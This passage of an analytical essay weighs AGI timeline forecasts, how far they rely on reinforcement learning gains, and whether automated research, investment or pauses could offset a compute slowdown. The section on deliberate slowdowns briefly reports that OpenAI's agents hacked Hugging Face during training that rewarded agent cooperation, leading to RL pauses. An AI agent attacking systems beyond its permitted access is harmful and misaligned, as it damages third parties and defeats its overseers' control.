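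One reader who agreed with him had once given AGI a double-digit percentage chance of arriving in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, but now thought that scaling up RL on programming tasks was unlikely to be enough. This reader now saw perhaps an 8% chance each year of a breakthrough that would lead to superhuman coders within another year or two. Another reader put the chance of a quick breakthrough at about 0.3% a year through 2027. The large gap between these estimates reflects how uncertain people are about what might replace RL.

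By April 2026, Greenblatt's forecast had probably moved earlier again. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecaster who appears to be Greenblatt said his views were close to Lifland's, though he expected the automated coder somewhat earlier than Lifland did and top-expert-dominating AI later. He also said his views were not very stable. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's later estimate for Anthropic.

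### Longer forecasts

Nesov's 2025 argument depends heavily on RL, but mostly for the years after 2028, once compute growth has slowed. Nesov gives conditions and approximate dates, which are hard to compare with Todd's percentages.

Ege Erdil argued for timelines of several decades in an essay for Epoch AI, which 80,000 Hours calls the most influential case against AGI in the near term. Todd's description suggests a wait of about 30 years. Erdil now gives more weight to an early arrival. In a debate with Kokotajlo, summarised in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems more capable than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

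Erdil's forecasts cover two different events, an intelligence explosion and full automation, but together they suggest "this decade or much later". If an intelligence explosion led quickly to full automation, his numbers would imply a nearly 10% chance of full automation a year through 2028 and less than 3% a year from then until 2040. The early probability depends on whether AI can speed up its own development, and Erdil has not tied it to how long RL's gains will last.

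Larger groups of forecasters give later dates. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026, the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does. That implies about a 40% chance by 2050, or less than 2% a year on average. The institute's definition is demanding because it requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

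On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date for the first general AI system was October 2032 as of July 2026. An aggregate of Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold, cited in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, gave even odds of AGI by 2030 in late 2025. These forecasts differ partly because they define AGI differently. The same source cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 when they were asked about occupations. We can't tell from these medians how much weight the forecasters gave to RL.

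### Do the distributions drop after 2030?

Most published forecasts show a long tail more clearly than a drop at a particular date. A median, such as those from Metaculus or the Forecasting Research Institute, can't show either. Todd's curve falls after 2028–2032, but he drew it to illustrate his argument and asks readers not to quote the exact numbers.

Lifland's December 2025 forecast offers a better check because he published three points on it. He gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. His probability rises by an average of 8 percentage points a year between the first two dates and by less than 1 point a year after that. If no automated coder exists at the start of a year, the chance that one arrives during that year averages about 11% in the first period and 3% in the second.

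A long tail alone could produce some of that difference, but a lognormal curve with the same 10% and 50% points as Lifland's forecast would reach 90% around 2054, about 30 years earlier than his does. His longer tail fits a model in which inputs grow more slowly later on, though these three percentiles can't show whether the annual probability drops in 2030, in 2035 or gradually over decades.

The AI Futures Project gave the same explanation in a reply to a reader, attributing the spread of its later dates partly to the distribution's structure and partly to slower growth in compute and human labour. It did not mention RL. Kokotajlo's later distribution, as Ord reproduced it, declined more gently.

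The published numbers support a gradual decline caused by slower growth in inputs, not a sharp drop in 2030. None of them shows a separate drop caused by the end of RL's gains.

### What changed forecasters' minds?

Forecasts have shifted in only some of the ways we would expect if RL were the main reason for high probabilities of AGI before 2030. In that case, they would have moved earlier after o1 and o3, later when RL disappointed in 2025, and later again as RL's share of compute stopped rising.

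Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was the forecaster who most clearly shortened his timeline after the first reasoning models. 80,000 Hours reports that he went from "as soon as 10 years" in autumn 2024 to "probably 3–5 years away" in January 2025. Kokotajlo's forecast moved later instead. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that his median for an intelligence explosion went from 2027 to 2028 between summer 2024 and April 2025, a period that included both o1 and o3.

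During 2025, Greenblatt's forecast moved later in direct response to RL's results. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians had also moved about two years later by December, but mostly because they had found that their earlier model, partly due to a bug, exaggerated how much partly automated research would speed up progress. They wrote that improvements to the model had changed their views more than new evidence had, so their revision provides little evidence about RL.

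The 2026 revisions are the strongest evidence that the forecasts don't depend heavily on RL's early gains. By then, RL compute probably no longer had room to grow very fast, and Kokotajlo had expected progress to slow. Instead, in the spring he moved his median for the automated coder about a year and a half earlier. In the autumn, Lifland moved his median for a superhuman researcher about three years earlier. Patel also moved his forecast for superintelligence several years earlier. They were responding mainly to evidence that AI had become useful in AI research.

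METR's report influenced most of these changes, so they are not independent confirmations, and Anthropic redacted much of the report's evidence. Patel also thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for helping to research and write significant parts of his essay. Mother Jones describes the people most worried about these risks as a small world, and quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra saying the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. If METR's estimate proves too high, several forecasters will probably move their forecasts later together.

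### The forecasts ranked

The ranking reflects how much the probability of AGI before 2030 would probably fall if RL's unusually fast gains ended now. "Stated" means the forecaster has described the link to RL, and "inferred" means the link follows only from the evidence the forecast uses. For forecasts made in 2025, the ranking is based on the reasoning at the time.

| Forecast | Event and probability | How RL enters | Compute slowdown included? | Dependence on RL |
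| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo's exponential test, December 2025 | Automated coder in 2030, or 2034 with the slower trend | Through the trend since 2024 | Yes | High, stated |
| Nesov, 2025 | Progress continues after 2028 only if RL creates new abilities | As a stated input | Yes | High, mainly after 2028, stated |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | Very fast progress less likely than he had thought | As a stated input, tested against results | Not in this update | Medium to high, stated |
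| Todd, October 2026 | Transformative AI, about 40% before 2030 | As a stated driver and through the trend since 2024 | Yes, after 2028 | Medium, inferred |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | Through progress on tasks that can be checked | Not central to the new argument | Medium, inferred |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI, 35–65% before 2028 | Through the recent pace of progress | Yes, but mostly after the forecast dates | Low to medium, inferred |
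| Kokotajlo's own forecast, December 2025 | Automated coder, median 2030 | Through the time-horizon trend, with RL's boost expected to fade | Yes | Low to medium, partly stated |
| Patel, June 2025 | On-the-job learning, median 2032 | Hardly at all | Yes, after 2030 | Low, inferred |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion, about 20% before 2029 | No stated link | Not stated | Unknown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system, median October 2032 | No stated link | Not stated | Unknown |
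| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI, median 2050 if it arrives before 2100 | No stated link | Not stated | Unknown |

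## Could progress continue through the slowdown or soon recover?

If AGI hasn't arrived by the time compute growth slows, it could still arrive soon after. Researchers might find a successor to RL, AI might automate enough AI research to make up for scarce compute, or AI revenue might pay for more chips and power. The slowdown might also be too mild to delay AGI for long. Automated AI research is the most likely of these to fully offset the slowdown before the early 2030s, but the evidence from 2026 doesn't show that it is strong enough yet. Deliberate restraint, however, would delay AGI even if RL and compute could both keep growing.

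### A successor to RL

Todd writes for 80,000 Hours that a new driver of progress has recently appeared every one or two years. More fundamental advances, such as deep learning and the transformer, have come roughly once a decade. He thinks this happens because researchers can tell when the returns from one method are falling and start looking for another, not because of luck.

The history of AI gives some support to the idea that new discoveries could keep progress going. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the main discoveries behind today's models: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained with human feedback in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. If we add coding agents, which became widely useful in early 2026, three advances have arrived in about four years. But counting agents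 separately is generous, since they are largely reasoning models with memory and tools, and the list leaves out ideas that failed.

If new drivers arrive at random, once every two years on average, the chance of none in four years is about 14%. If the average is once every four years, the chance is 37%. Three examples are too few to show which rate is right.

For larger advances, Scott Alexander makes an optimistic argument from Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. The transformer has gone nine years without an equally important successor, so he expects a median wait of another nine. In its simplest form, the rule puts the chance of waiting more than *t* further years at 9/(9 + *t*), which gives a 25% chance of a successor within three years but also a 10% chance of waiting more than 81.

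Alexander expects the actual wait to be shorter because the number of AI researchers is growing unusually fast. He thinks such growth usually makes up for good ideas getting harder to find. But that growth is also likely to slow. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and Todd expects the talent pool to limit such growth from the early 2030s.

Suppose each new driver takes ten times as much total research effort as the one before. If yearly effort grows fourfold each year, drivers arrive every 1.7 years, close to the recent record. If effort only doubles each year after the slowdown, the first gap is 2.5 years and the gaps eventually widen to 3.3 years. With 1.5-fold growth, the first gap is 3.2 years and the gaps eventually widen to 5.7 years. The first gap is shorter because yearly effort is already so large when the slowdown begins. A compute slowdown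 in 2029 would therefore leave a good chance of one new driver in the early 2030s, but later ones would take longer.

New drivers of progress may also need better base models. Reasoning training didn't seem to work before 2023, according to 80,000 Hours, because models made too many mistakes to reach correct answers that the training could reward. If the next method has a similar requirement, slower growth in pretraining would delay it no matter how many researchers were looking for it.

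Alexander also thinks laboratories already have proposals for new methods but won't risk pursuing them while language models keep improving with scale. If scaling stops improving the models, he expects a few months of confusion, after which one of the proposals will work and "scaling will continue from wherever it left off".

A new method would help if language models stopped benefiting from more compute, but it would help less if compute became scarce. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, after three years laboratories would have an eighth of the compute they would otherwise have had. The method would have to be eight times as efficient to make up the difference, and that factor would double with each further year.

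### Continual learning

The leading candidate to follow RL is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release. Developers now stop adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, before customers use it. The model can draw on notes and earlier messages, but correcting it doesn't change its parameters.

In October 2026, 80,000 Hours still counted this among the biggest weaknesses of current systems. Another is that they learn poorly from small amounts of data. Both make them worse at long jobs that need a lot of background knowledge. Researchers are working on these problems, but in November Dwarkesh Patel still thought models couldn't learn on the job.

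People disagree about what stands in the way of continual learning. In a discussion among readers of Astral Codex Ten, one cited the researcher Steven Byrnes's argument that a model trained mainly to imitate text can't become a true continual learner through further training. If so, developers might have to start again with a different design. Another reader thought the obstacle was mostly cost, because each customer would need a separate copy of the model, which would have to start learning again whenever the developer released a better one.

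These are informal opinions, but they have opposite implications for a slowdown. If the obstacle is cost, slower progress would make continual learning more attractive, because each customer's copy would stay useful for longer. If continual learning requires a new design, developers would need many experiments while compute for experiments was growing slowly.

Updating the parameters wouldn't be enough if the model learned too slowly. One reader pointed out that a person might need to see a task 5 to 10 times, so an agent that learned 100 times more slowly would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations. Todd thinks models might get far enough without a breakthrough, through more pretraining and the ability to process more text at once, both of which also require compute.

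### AI that does AI research

Anthropic and OpenAI both report that AI does a growing share of their research. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. Claude "leads" work when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

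Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard way to measure the share of R&D work that AI leads, and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The index measures who does the work, not how much faster it produces better models.

OpenAI says its best internal model can do the work of a human intern. In July it also reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share can't keep growing at this rate for long, for the same reason that RL's share of training compute couldn't. Automated AI researchers also run on chips, which leaves less compute for experiments.

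Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI's contribution could keep progress accelerating with no growth in staff or compute. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models do more research, and that research produces better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1.

Here *r* is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%, *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and *c* is the number of points gained when the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by 1. They estimate that *r* is about 1 and *c* is about 6.5, so the acceleration is self-sustaining if each point raises research effort by more than about 15%.

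Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point in a model's score actually raises engineers' productivity by no more than about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the benefit of each extra point is increasing.

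AI could offset a compute slowdown without the gain reaching 15% a point, because compute and staff would still be growing. With a gain of 9% a point, each improvement in algorithms leads to another a little more than half as large, which leads to a third, and so on. Together, these rounds multiply the effect of growth in staff and compute by about 2.3. If that growth halved, the multiplier would have to double to keep capabilities improving at the same pace, which would take a gain of about 12% a point. If AI has only doubled research productivity so far, the gain would have to rise from about 4% to 10% a point. These figures extend the paper's model and ignore how long each round takes, but they suggest AI's contribution would have to become considerably stronger.

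The 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that Lifland and colleagues calculated for Anthropic would already be a large effect. If it stayed constant while a halving of compute growth slowed progress by 35–50%, Anthropic would still advance at 0.85 to 1.1 times the pace it would have had with full compute growth and no help from AI. Progress would be slower than today, but this would not be the start of decades of slow progress.

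AI's help may not stay constant, though. It works best on research tasks that a computer can check, and the remaining tasks then limit the pace. If two necessary steps each account for half the cost of training a model, making one ten times cheaper reduces the total by 45%, and no further improvement to that step can bring the total saving above 50%. A similar limit has already appeared at Anthropic, where human code review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

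AI might also improve quickly at research and mathematics without getting much better at less clearly defined work. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It could still lead to AGI if the automated researchers discovered, for example, how to make models learn efficiently after release.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall caused by chip or energy shortages unlikely, because it sees no flattening in the trends so far. But compute has been growing as fast as ever, so the trends can't show what happens when that growth slows.

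### What money can speed up

AI revenue could pay for a great deal of new computing capacity, but some of it would take years to build at any price.

| Limit | What more money can do soon | What still takes years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A laboratory's access to chips | Outbid other customers | Increasing the world's supply |
| Electricity | Pay two or three times the usual price | Building large power plants |
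| Chip factories | Buy capacity that now makes phone chips | Building new factories |
| Lithography machines | Get a machine ahead of another buyer | Making more mirrors and machines |

In the short term, much additional spending only changes who gets the chips. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel suggests that anyone who could buy a lithography machine for $400 million should wait and resell it for more than $1 billion, which would not add another machine to the supply. Similarly, Anthropic or Google can rent computing capacity from SpaceX at two or three times the usual price, but that leaves less for everyone else.

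To increase supply, somebody would have to pay suppliers to expand ahead of demand. Patel thought $10 billion for the mirror maker Carl Zeiss would make a difference, but that every other supplier would need similar help. He doubted that the AI labs would provide it soon, because he expected them to earn hundreds of billions of dollars in 2027 while the industry's capital spending would be about $2 trillion. Todd is more hopeful because TSMC has spent only $150 billion on new capacity in the past five years and could spend far more if AI revenue reached trillions.

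If high revenue in 2029 led companies to approve new chip factories that year, those factories would not begin to add supply until 2033 or 2034. Investment could therefore end the slowdown in the mid-2030s, but it could prevent the slowdown only if companies ordered the extra capacity in the next year or two. A forecaster who expects this recovery would have the annual probability of AGI rise again in the mid-2030s, leaving less probability for later decades.

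A recovery would also need far more spending than before. At current prices, the hardware for 100 gigawatts of capacity would cost about $5 trillion. Patel thinks the total could reach $7–10 trillion a year, including the buildings and power plants for later expansion. The upper figure is close to a tenth of the world economy, so spending couldn't keep multiplying for long unless AI made the economy grow much faster.

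There is little sign so far that AI has raised productivity much. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. Spending by AI companies can grow much faster than the economy for a while, but not once it has reached a tenth of the economy.

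Some data-centre projects also face opposition that money may not overcome. Local protests led companies to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and a state ban would block construction even if a company were willing to pay more for electricity.

### A gradual slowdown

Even if compute growth doesn't recover, AGI might arrive only a little late. In Todd's medium path, AI is close to automating coding at the leading companies when progress begins to slow, and finishes automating it in the early 2030s. AI research might then accelerate enough to produce AI better than human experts about a year later. Without that acceleration, it could take three to ten years. If coding were automated in 2032, AGI would arrive in 2033 in the faster case and between 2035 and 2042 in the slower one.

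The length of the delay depends mostly on how close AI is to AGI when progress slows. Suppose that from the start of 2030, two years of progress at the old pace took three to five years, as Todd expects if chip production limits compute growth. A system that was one year away at the old pace would then arrive between mid-2031 and mid-2032, and one that was five years away would arrive between mid-2037 and mid-2042. The nearer system might arrive sooner, since the slowdown will probably begin gradually and its effect on progress will lag.

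"Soon or somewhat later" is therefore a reasonable forecast for someone who expects the models of 2029 to need only modest improvements, but much less so for someone who thinks they will lack an important ability that more compute and checkable tasks won't provide. In Todd's long path, AI becomes superhuman at clearly defined tasks but remains poor at long, ill-defined work. If coding is half of an engineer's job, making it ten times faster only roughly doubles the engineer's output.

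This could slow investment too. Once AI had automated the tasks that computers can check, revenue would stop growing, free models would catch up and profit margins would shrink. Companies would then have less money and less reason to build the computing capacity that might solve the remaining problems. Todd thinks most such obstacles can be overcome but could delay AGI until the late 2030s.

### Slowing down on purpose

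Companies or governments could also delay AGI while RL and compute still had room to grow. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then paused RL for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause, saying it would not train its most capable models to use tools until it had added safeguards.

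Safety problems are likely to affect RL early because models learn to act on their own through RL. 80,000 Hours traces the Hugging Face attack to recent training that rewarded cooperation and enabled thousands of agents to work together. RL's fast gains could therefore end because developers decide that some training is too dangerous, even if it still works.

The short pauses probably had little effect on the chance of AGI before 2030. If the time horizon doubles every four months, stopping all progress for two weeks loses about an eighth of a doubling, and OpenAI stopped only some of its training. In the earlier illustration, a compute slowdown in January 2028 led to three fewer doublings by January 2030. A complete halt would have to last a year to have the same effect.

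A year-long halt would reduce the chance of AGI before 2030 by the same amount as that compute slowdown, from 62% to 38% in the illustration. If progress then resumed at its old pace, models would reach tasks that take a person ten years in mid-2031, compared with early 2033 under the compute slowdown, and the gap would widen for longer tasks. A pause would therefore shift probability to the first few years after 2030, while a lasting compute slowdown would spread it over a longer period. If companies kept adding chips during the pause, progress might even be faster afterwards.

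Withholding models could also slow compute growth by reducing revenue. Dylan Patel said in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were withholding their best models, which made it harder for them to earn more from each chip and outbid other buyers. The companies could still improve their models internally, so withholding them might delay the public's access to AGI more than its development.

A much longer slowdown would need agreement that doesn't yet exist. In June, Anthropic called for a global way to slow or pause frontier development and to verify that others were doing the same. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged governments to regulate AI and urged the industry to support a broader slowdown. According to Ghaffary, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies could pace themselves, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg favoured independent evaluators and advisers.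 President Trump called fears about the technology "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

Patel expects China to speed up regardless of what American companies do. If he is right, a pause in the United States would delay AGI only until someone else reached it, though that could take years. He estimates that each leading Chinese laboratory except ByteDance has at most 200 megawatts of computing capacity, while he expects Anthropic to have more than 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

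Most forecasters don't say how they allow for a pause. Todd's odds apply only "absent a major pause", and Lifland and colleagues' November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. An overall probability based on these forecasts has to be lower to account for the chance of a deliberate slowdown. For example, if there is a one in four chance of a pause long enough to rule out AGI before 2030, Todd's 40% becomes 30%.
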